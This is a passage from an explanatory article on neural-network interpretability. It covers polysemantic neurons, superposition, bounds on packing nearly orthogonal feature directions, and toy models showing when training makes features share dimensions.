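Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons roughly matched this formula. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons with 256 neurons, and still 4 with 4,096. Such collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons is on the order of the square of the number of features.

The paired features have exactly opposite directions, but the layer doesn't represent more features than it has neurons, so this isn't superposition. This kind of polysemanticity might also have a different remedy. One proposal is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and train further, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature.

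No one knows how often this happens in language models. A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes were. The authors agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also acknowledged that language models are seldom trained with this kind of penalty. The 2024 paper gives noise in the neurons as another possible cause.

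Polysemantic neurons are therefore consistent with superposition but don't prove it. The distinction matters in practice because a single rotation can separate features that are merely at an angle to the neurons, but no rotation can give n features a coordinate each when n is larger than m. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* demonstrates no case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

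### A toy model with neurons

The main toy model of Elhage and colleagues can't show when neurons become polysemantic, because it has no neurons in its hidden layer. Its output depends on its weights W only through the product WᵀW, and rotating the layer by a matrix O leaves this unchanged: (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. They therefore built a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

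Here x is the list of feature values and x′ is the model's reconstruction of it. Each column of W now shows which neurons represent a feature, and each row shows which features a neuron responds to.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trained a small model with 10 features and 5 neurons. Each feature had three-quarters of the weight of the one before it in the loss. Models this small often settle on poor solutions, so the paper trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and kept the best. When features were often active, the neurons were monosemantic, meaning each represented one feature. As the features became sparser, some neurons began to represent a few features each, and then more. At intermediate levels, the same model contained both kinds of neuron. Even then, each feature typically used a particular set of neurons, and the best solution kept the same pattern of weights over whole ranges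 of sparsity.

The experiment shows that a privileged basis can produce monosemantic neurons and that sparsity can make them polysemantic without any change to the architecture. It is less informative about why a real MLP would mix features, because the task is only to copy the input. The hidden ReLU doesn't help with copying, so training leads the model to bypass it where possible. If the hidden layer has adjustable constants, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU changes nothing. Without constants, a model with enough features produces the same effect by averaging over many of them.

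### How interpretable are real neurons?

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to explain every neuron in a language model. It used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, based on texts marked with the neuron's activations. GPT-4 then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched. Only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variance. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

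A neuron can score low without being polysemantic. It may respond to one thing that is hard to describe in a sentence, or GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, since its explanations were worse than human-written ones. A high-scoring explanation can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons responded to all and only the texts that their explanations described, and whether changing a neuron changed the model's use of the concept. Even the explanations rated most confidently had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little effect on the model's use of the concepts.

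*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of GPT-2 neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text, and found an overlap of more than 60 per cent between positive and negative film reviews. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because two random selections of that size would share about 30 per cent of their neurons, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear in both.

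Work from 2026 makes neurons look considerably more useful. In the verb experiment, Arora and colleagues used a better method for ranking neurons and found that about 200, counting the same neuron at different tokens separately, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for singular or plural verbs almost perfectly. They needed about as many latents from sparse autoencoders, the usual alternative to neurons.

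Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same family of model for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together across ten million prompts. One group of six makes the model more likely to follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has one neuron in each of six layers, which together contain 86,016 neurons. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model gave its preferred next word an average probability of 0.57. Setting the six neurons to zero changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Setting all the others in those layers to zero, except four that are active on most text, changed it by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, so they are largely redundant with one another.

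Within any one of those layers, this feature comes close to having its own neuron. Other groups are larger, with eight neurons in two layers for addition and 42 in four layers for multiplication. Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3 per cent. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. Neither study shows that the neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron that matters for verbs may matter for something unrelated in other text.

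Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this more directly by measuring how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be distinguished from those that activate others. In a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as the features of a transcoder, a model trained to imitate an MLP using many sparse units, when the test used only each neuron's strongest activations. When it also included weaker ones, the neurons did worse, and the texts that activated a neuron fell into several coherent clusters. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a toy model, where many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. A researcher who looks only at the texts that activate a neuron most will therefore tend to overestimate how monosemantic it is.

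In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, between 58 and 83 per cent of the transcoder's feature activations came from features whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In early layers of the 4B model, the share was near zero. The matching features were active only about a third as often as their neurons, which suggests that they capture part of what each neuron responds to.

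Neurons did worst on rare, specific features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that activated most strongly on that phrase. The transcoder had such a unit for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, while the neurons had one for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, 20.1 per cent of the phrases had such a neuron.

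## How many features fit in a given number of dimensions

When features outnumber dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, so a layer's capacity depends on how much overlap it can tolerate. Published figures for this capacity differ enormously, partly because researchers count different things. Some count the directions that fit in the space when no two may overlap by more than a set amount. Others count the feature values that a later layer could read from one activation vector, or the distinct messages that a vector with limited precision can carry. Superposition is a claim about the number of readable feature values, which is easily confused with the other two counts.

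### Packing directions

One way to pick a random direction of length one is to toss a coin for each of its m coordinates and set the coordinate to 1/√m or −1/√m. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of m terms, each equally likely to be 1/m or −1/m. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a total of about 1/√m in size. For m = 4,096, the typical dot product is about 1/64, or 0.016, in size, so the two directions are within about one degree of a right angle.

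Large overlaps are very rare. The probability that the overlap of a random pair exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2), which for μ = 0.1 and m = 4,096 is less than three in a billion. Garg and colleagues combine this standard inequality with a count of the pairs. Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, the chance that any of them exceeds μ is at most n²e^(−mμ²/2). While that is below one, some arrangement must keep every overlap within μ, so the space has room for at least

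e^(mμ²/4)

directions. In 4,096 dimensions this comes to about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 leads to the same conclusion. By this lemma, we can map any N points, in any number of dimensions, into a space of about (log N)/ε² dimensions without changing any distance between them by more than a fraction ε. If the points are the origin and n mutually orthogonal unit vectors, the vectors' lengths and the distances between them hardly change. These determine the dot products, so the n vectors stay nearly orthogonal in far fewer than n dimensions. Noga Alon later proved that this is close to the best possible, since keeping all overlaps below μ takes at least on the order of log n / (μ² log(1/μ)) dimensions.

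### The least possible overlap

For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the squared overlaps always satisfy

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair twice. The proof that Shi and colleagues give is short. Put all the dot products wᵢ·wⱼ in an n × n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the vectors have only m coordinates. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each. That gives n²/m, and subtracting n for the diagonal leaves the bound.

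Five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, exactly reach the lower bound on total squared overlap, which is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, and the five together contribute 7.5. Arrangements that reach the bound are called unit-norm tight frames.

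Dividing the bound by the n(n − 1) terms in the sum gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this average, which is the Welch bound:

maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The Welch bound for the pentagon is 0.61, well below the pentagon's largest overlap of 0.81, because only arrangements whose overlaps are all equal in size reach the bound, such as the three directions at 120 degrees.

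For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. The expected total squared overlap for random directions is n(n − 1)/m, only 0.4 per cent above the minimum. So when features greatly outnumber dimensions, arranging their directions carefully barely lowers the average squared overlap. It can still prevent unusually large overlaps, which reach about 0.11 among a million random directions, and control which features overlap with which.

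### From overlap to interference

Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee accurate readings, because interference from all the active features adds up. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions gives its features random directions, and a later layer reads each feature along its own direction. If 100 other features are active with the value 1, an inactive feature's reading is the sum of 100 overlaps, each about 1/64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the typical error is (√100)/64, or about 0.16. With 1,000 active features, it is about 0.5, half the value of an active feature.

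Those errors are typical when the active features are chosen without regard to their directions. If the 100 active features were the ones, out of a million, whose directions overlapped most with that of the feature being read, the error would be about 6. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for k active features in m dimensions. Interference grows like √(k/m) when the active features are random, but in proportion to k when an adversary may choose them.

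### A formal definition

To count readable features, one has to say what reading a feature means. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: the direction of each feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other.
- Recoverability: a single decoder ψ, which estimates all the feature values from the activation vector, achieves Rᵢ² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set, where ε is a stated tolerance.

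Here Rᵢ² is the share of the variation in a feature's value that the decoder accounts for:

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The definition doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so two overlapping features could satisfy it even in a layer with dimensions to spare. Shi and colleagues therefore also divide the largest number of features that meet both conditions by m, and call the result the packing degree. A packing degree above 1 means the layer has more readable features than dimensions.

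The result depends on which decoders are allowed. Suppose the two opposite on-off features that share one dimension are each active on 1 per cent of inputs. A ReLU decoder then has an R² of 0.99 for both, while the best linear decoder has 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the layer has a packing degree of 2 for ReLU decoders and 0 for linear ones. Prieto and colleagues therefore call superposition linear when a linear decoder is good enough and non-linear when only some other decoder is.

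The figure of 0.5 is one case of a general limit. If n features stored in m dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear decoders can account for at most m/n of their variance on average. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.4 per cent. Prieto and colleagues point out that correlated features can escape this limit. If the values of n features vary together so closely that they have only m degrees of freedom, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly. The overlaps then help, because each feature's value carries information about the others.

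R² can be low even when the interference is small beside a feature's value of 1, as with the error of 0.16 above, because sparse features have very little variance. If 100 of a million on-off features are active on each input, the variance of each is about 0.0001, while the interference has a variance of 0.024. The low R² reflects a real problem for decoding, since a decoder that counted every reading above 0.5 as an active feature would raise about 700 false alarms on each input, compared with 100 features that were actually active.

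### One linear readout for each feature

Garg and colleagues use a different standard, in which every reading must fall within ε of the true value. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) takes the same standard from earlier work by Hänni and colleagues. Garg and colleagues also split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the model writes features into the activation vector as a sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that the model can read each feature's value by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed readout direction for that feature.

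They then ask how many dimensions a layer needs to satisfy both claims on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. They find that on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. The constants depend on ε.

The upper bound follows from packing. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the packing formula gives about 4k² log n / ε² dimensions. With a million features, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can guarantee an error below 0.5 when four features are active. Ten active features would require about 22,000 dimensions.

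The lower bound is harder to prove because feature directions can overlap without interfering, as "cat" and "happy" did. Garg and colleagues study the n × n table of products vᵢ·wⱼ, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most m. Alon's theorem says that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if m is too small, every group of about n/4k features contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k.

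A theorem in graph theory, due to Turán, turns this into a statement about a single feature. If every group of that size contains an interfering pair, there must be so many interfering pairs that some readout picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these have the same sign. When those k are active together with the value 1, their interference adds up to more than ε, and the reading fails. (The proof requires ε to be larger than √5 k^(3/2)/√n, which is about 0.07 for a million features with ten active.)

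### Using sparsity to decode

A decoder that uses sparsity can work with fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few linear measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the list is the n feature values, and the measurements are the m coordinates of the activation vector. For suitable feature directions, on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero values.

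Suppose two different lists, each with k nonzero values, gave the same activation vector. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values and would give the zero vector. So the vector determines the list as long as no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels out. The three directions at 120 degrees do cancel out. The theorems assume a stronger condition called the restricted isometry property, which requires every combination of a few directions to have nearly the length it would have if the directions were orthogonal. Random directions usually satisfy this. The number of ways to choose 2k directions out of n grows roughly like e^(2k log(n/k)), while the probability that a particular choice fails shrinks exponentially with m, so m has to grow in proportion to k log(n/k).

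The usual decoder is basis pursuit, which picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed vector. This sum is much easier to minimise than the number of nonzero values, which may require trying every possible set of features. Under a strong enough restricted isometry property, both rules give the same list. In the three-feature plane with the first two features at t, for example, the non-negative lists that fit are (t, t, 0) and any list made by adding the same positive amount to all three values. The correct list, (t, t, 0), has the smallest sum, whereas separate ReLU readouts gave half the true values.

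Recovering k active features out of n takes about 2k log(n/k) dimensions when the directions are random and the features have a typical list of non-negative values, according to a result that Li and colleagues cite. In 4,096 dimensions, this limiting formula allows for roughly 250 active features out of a million. With fewer dimensions than the formula requires, recovery fails abruptly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that researchers have used the compressed-sensing bound to estimate how much superposition is possible. These estimates describe what an optimiser could extract from the activation vector, which may be more than the model's next layer can extract.

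### What limited precision allows

Counting the distinguishable vectors gives a much looser limit. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values less than δ apart are indistinguishable, then m coordinates can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With 16 bits per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates can hold 65,536 bits. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,470 bits, so limited precision doesn't prevent the vector from storing that pattern. Precision would be an obstacle without sparsity, because a million independent features that are each active half the time require a million bits.

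The number of dimensions hardly limits how many features can be stored if there is no limit on precision. Two features with whole-number values from 0 to 9 fit in one dimension as h = f₁ + 0.1f₂, so 3 and 1 become 3.1. This representation is linear, but no single dot product can separate the digits, and an error of 0.1 would change the second value.

Li and colleagues describe a stranger code that needs only 2k dimensions. Number the features, and suppose that features 2 and 5 are active. Multiply out (y − 2)²(y − 5)² to get

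y⁴ − 14y³ + 69y² − 140y + 100

and store the four numbers −14, 69, −140 and 100. To check feature 5, set y = 5, and the result is 0. For feature 3 the result is 4. Each check is a dot product between the stored numbers and powers of y, plus a constant, so the features are readable by a linear rule with a threshold even though the vector is not a sum of feature directions. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't apply to it because that bound assumes linear representation. The price is precision. With 100 active features out of a million, some of the stored numbers could have more than a thousand digits.

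*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition by information instead of recovery. It uses the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate how many neurons would be needed to transmit a layer's features without interference. By its definition, the layer is in superposition when that number exceeds its dimensions. This method gives a figure for a real network, but the figure depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, and it doesn't show whether the next layer could read any particular feature.

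### What the next layer can read

A neuron in the next MLP starts from a single dot product and doesn't search for the sparsest explanation of the whole vector, so it is closer to the linear readout of Garg and colleagues than to basis pursuit. They also prove that the neuron's added constant and nonlinearity don't help much by their standard. Suppose a neuron with an increasing activation function has a positive output exactly when an on-off feature is active. An increasing function preserves order, so the dot product must already be larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it. This still requires nearly k² log n dimensions. Several layers might do better, but Garg and colleagues leave even two-layer decoders as an open problem.

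The ReLU's advantage with two features in one dimension doesn't contradict this, because Garg and colleagues require a decoder to succeed on every combination of features, including the rare ones where the ReLU fails. A language model can work well without that guarantee, because mistakes on combinations that almost never occur in text matter little.

For random inputs, the requirement is much lower. Suppose that exactly k on-off features are active and their directions are random, so that each reading is off by about √(k/m). A threshold works if the lowest reading among the k active features is still above the highest among the n − k inactive ones. The lowest will be roughly √(2 log k) typical errors below 1, and the highest will be roughly √(2 log(n − k)) typical errors above 0. The gap between 0 and 1 has to cover both, which gives the formula of Li and colleagues:

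m ≈ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))²

When k is tiny compared with n, this formula approaches 2k log n, the same as for the sparse-optimisation decoders. So most of the gap between k² and k comes from requiring success on every input, and a neuron with a well-chosen threshold can avoid that gap on most inputs. At realistic sizes the formula somewhat overestimates the dimensions needed. Under Li and colleagues' more exact version for finite sizes, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can handle about 80 active features out of a million before errors become likely. The threshold should be nearer to 1 than to 0, because inactive features, which can cause false alarms, far outnumber active ones.

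Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same contrast for other arrangements of directions. In their model, ReLU readouts identify the active features on almost all random inputs when k is up to the order of m/log n, if the directions are close to a tight frame and no two overlap much. If the readouts must work on every input, k can only be on the order of √m. For directions that reach the Welch bound, they calculate this limit exactly. A million such directions in 4,096 dimensions, if they exist, would allow 32 active features.

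Real text falls between random and worst-case inputs. Features such as "legal text" and "contract" are often active together, and if their directions also overlap, errors will be more common than the random model predicts. Training could prevent this by giving such features well-separated directions, or arrange them so that the interference is useful, as in the correlated case above.

Garg and colleagues conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features in a form that the next layer can easily use. This is correct when the number of active features k and the allowed error ε are fixed, because the dimensions needed then grow only with the logarithm of the number of features n. But the exponent shrinks quickly as k grows. In 4,096 dimensions, with an allowed error of 0.5 on every input, their construction guarantees room for 10¹¹¹ features if one is active at a time, about 9 million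 if four are, and 28,000 if five are. If six are active, it guarantees only about 1,200, fewer than the 4,096 that orthogonal directions provide. Random inputs permit larger k, but capacity follows a similar pattern. The finite-size formula of Li and colleagues gives nearly a trillion features for k = 50, about 43,000 for k = 100, and fewer than orthogonal directions provide for k = 150.

The number of features a real layer could store therefore depends heavily on how many are active at each token, which nobody can measure without knowing what the features are. The theorems also show only that suitable directions exist, not that training finds them.

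The number of features the next layer can read at once is also limited. An MLP that expands 4,096 dimensions fourfold has 16,384 neurons, so it takes 16,384 dot products with the residual stream. It can't have a neuron for each of a million features, even if all of them are linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues observe that this suggests layers do more than extract features one by one.

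## When training makes features share dimensions

Even if a layer has room for many overlapping features, training may not put them there. To find out when it does, Elhage and colleagues gave their main toy model a list of feature values as input. The model compresses the list into a narrower layer and is trained to reconstruct it from there.

### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n feature values. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. The features are independent of one another. The model compresses the list to m numbers and then reconstructs it:

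h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the feature direction wᵢ, which also serves as the readout, and b contains a learned constant for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which stands in for how much the feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear feature would be very important to a network that distinguishes dog breeds.

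Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU for comparison. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances that fell by 30 per cent from each feature to the next, the linear version gave each of the five most important features its own dimension at every level of sparsity. It did not store the other fifteen and output their average values. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As p fell, it began to store more than five features, starting with pairs of less important ones that pointed in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions for longest, but at the lowest values of p they also overlapped with others. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

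### Feature benefit and interference

To see why the linear version never uses superposition, suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues to show that the loss is then proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first sum feature benefit, because it falls as the model represents more features, and the second sum interference. Suppose two features of importance 1 share one dimension. If the model stores one and drops the other, the loss is 1. If it stores them along +1 and −1, the feature benefit terms are zero but the interference is 2. Shortening both directions to length 0.71 makes each sum 0.5, for a total loss of 1. Storing both features therefore never gives the linear model a lower loss than dropping one.

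The ReLU changes the interference term. When features are very sparse, inputs with no active features or only one dominate the loss. With none active, the output is ReLU(b), so only positive constants cause errors. With only feature i active, at a value of 1, the error is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

An inactive feature j now adds to the error only if wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ is positive. Negative overlaps add no error, and a slightly negative constant keeps small positive overlaps from adding any. The constant also lowers the outputs for active features, but longer feature directions can partly make up for this. For example, if bᵢ = −0.2 and ‖wᵢ‖² = 1.2, the model outputs 1 for a value of 1 and 0.4 for a value of 0.5.

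Inputs with several active features still cause errors, as they did with three features in a plane. The benefit of storing an extra feature has to outweigh these errors, which become rarer as p falls.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues calculate this trade-off exactly for the earlier example, where two independent on-off features share one dimension along +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are on, because then h = 0 and the readout is 0 for both, which gives a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p².

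If the model instead gives one feature the whole dimension and always reads the other as off, the expected error is p. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

This comparison slightly favours sharing, because it assumes the model outputs zero for a feature it has dropped. If the model outputs the feature's average value, p, instead, the error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing gives a lower error only when p is below 1/3.

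The share of each feature's variance that the ReLU readout explains is

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as p falls. The best linear readout stays at 1/2 because each feature contributes half of the variance of h, whatever the value of p.

### Phase changes

The same calculation shows why a model's treatment of a feature can change abruptly. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is Ip when the model drops the second, p when it drops the first, and (1 + I)p² when it stores both in opposite directions. At p = 0.2, the loss is lowest if the model drops the second feature when I is below 0.25, stores both when I is between 0.25 and 4, and drops the first when I is above 4. At p = 0.01, storing both is best for any I between about 0.01 and 99, but when p is above 1/2, storing both is never best.

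As I rises past 0.25, the best direction for the second feature jumps from length zero to length one. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They plotted a phase diagram for their own model with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The trained models fell into the three regions the theory predicted, with mostly sharp boundaries. A diagram for three features in two dimensions also had sharp boundaries. When the third feature was important enough, it got a dimension to itself, and the other two features shared the other dimension, pointing in opposite directions.

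In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for models without constants. He found another arrangement, which is best when both features are important and often active. Both directions are about 0.71 with the same sign, so the model outputs the average of the two features for each. If both features are always active, the total error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one. With a learned constant, dropping one would also give 1/12. He also found that the loss sometimes has two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one.

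### Pentagons and other shapes

More features can share dimensions in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They estimated how many features each model had learned by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions, since a direction's length is near one if the model represents the feature and near zero if it doesn't. The number of dimensions per learned feature stayed at about 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the models had arranged their features in opposite pairs. The researchers had expected this number to fall smoothly as the features became sparser.

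To examine individual features, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features together extend along the direction of feature i. A feature of length one that is orthogonal to all others has a dimensionality of 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the regular pentagon, whose squared overlaps add up to 1.5 for each feature, the dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

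The dimensionalities in the trained models clustered around a few fractions, each of which corresponded to a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves to be as far apart as possible. The resemblance comes from the loss. If every stored feature has a direction of length one and the constants are zero, minimising the loss mainly means minimising the positive overlap between directions.

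The larger arrangements consisted of small shapes in orthogonal subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with each other, which limits how many features can disturb any one reading.

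The shapes distort when the features differ. In a pentagon of features that were each active 5 per cent of the time, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Training had difficulty moving between such arrangements, so models often ended up in one that wasn't the best. In a larger model, individual features jumped from one dimensionality to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

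These experiments used an unlimited supply of new inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model, with 10,000 features and two dimensions, on fixed sets of examples. With few examples, the feature directions looked disorderly, but the activation vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon. The model had stored the examples instead of the features. With many examples, it arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Each of the five had a dimensionality noticeably below 2/5, probably because slight overlaps with the other 9,995 features added up in the denominator.

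Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, found that models learned features instead of memorizing individual examples once each feature had appeared in the training set about ten times. This held across different levels of sparsity in models with two dimensions, but was less clear in models with more. Rare features interfere less when they share dimensions, but a model needs more data to learn them.

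### A threshold for sharing

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a limited resource that training divides among the features. Their measure of a feature's share, which they call capacity, is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity equals its dimensionality Dᵢ, and the capacities of all features provably add up to at most m. If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before, it is best to spread capacity over many features. If each increase helps more, it is best to give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

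They work this out exactly for a model that computes something instead of reconstructing its input. The features are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of one, and the correct output is a single number:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The model has m neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron takes the dot product of its weights with x and squares it, and the model adds up the results and a constant. Multiplying out the squares gives

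Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

so overlapping directions add products of different features that the correct output doesn't contain. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where κ is the kurtosis of the feature values, the measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a normal distribution. Sparse features have a high kurtosis, because they are usually zero and occasionally far from it.

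The threshold is κ = 3, where both sums have a weight of 2. The error is then twice the total squared difference between two n × n tables. The first contains the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ, and the second has the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first table has rank at most m, and it is closest to the second when it keeps the m largest importances and drops the rest, so sharing dimensions doesn't reduce the error any further. Below κ = 3, interference counts for relatively more, and each feature again gets a full dimension or none.

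When κ is above 3, getting the squared terms right matters more than avoiding unwanted products, and features of similar importance share dimensions. Among the features that share, the most important can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. For features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, κ is 1.8/p. Sharing is then possible when p is below 0.6, and at p = 0.01 the importances can differ by a factor of up to about 90.

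Scherlis and colleagues repeated the experiment numerically with ReLU and GELU neurons (the GELU is a smoother relative of the ReLU). They found the same pattern of abrupt changes at mild sparsity and gradual sharing at high sparsity, but the geometry differed from that of the reconstruction model. As a feature became more important, its capacity rose steadily from 0 to 1 instead of staying near 1/2. All the features that shared dimensions belonged to one large group, rather than to separate pairs or pentagons. One large group makes the layer harder to interpret, because its coordinates mix many features however the layer is rotated. If the groups were small, some rotation would leave each coordinate responding to only a few features.

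Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that their shapes were "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their model. They expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less certain about the geometry and the sudden jumps during training. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of the basic results, so the doubt is about how far they apply. The model's prediction that rarer features cause more polysemanticity also fits InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a larger share of neurons is polysemantic in later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer.

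### Features that occur together

Features of real text are not independent, unlike the features discussed so far. "Contract" and "legal text" often appear together, while "this text is French" and "this text is German" rarely do. Elhage and colleagues imitated the first case with sets of features that were always active together, though with different values, and the second with sets in which only one feature could be active at a time.

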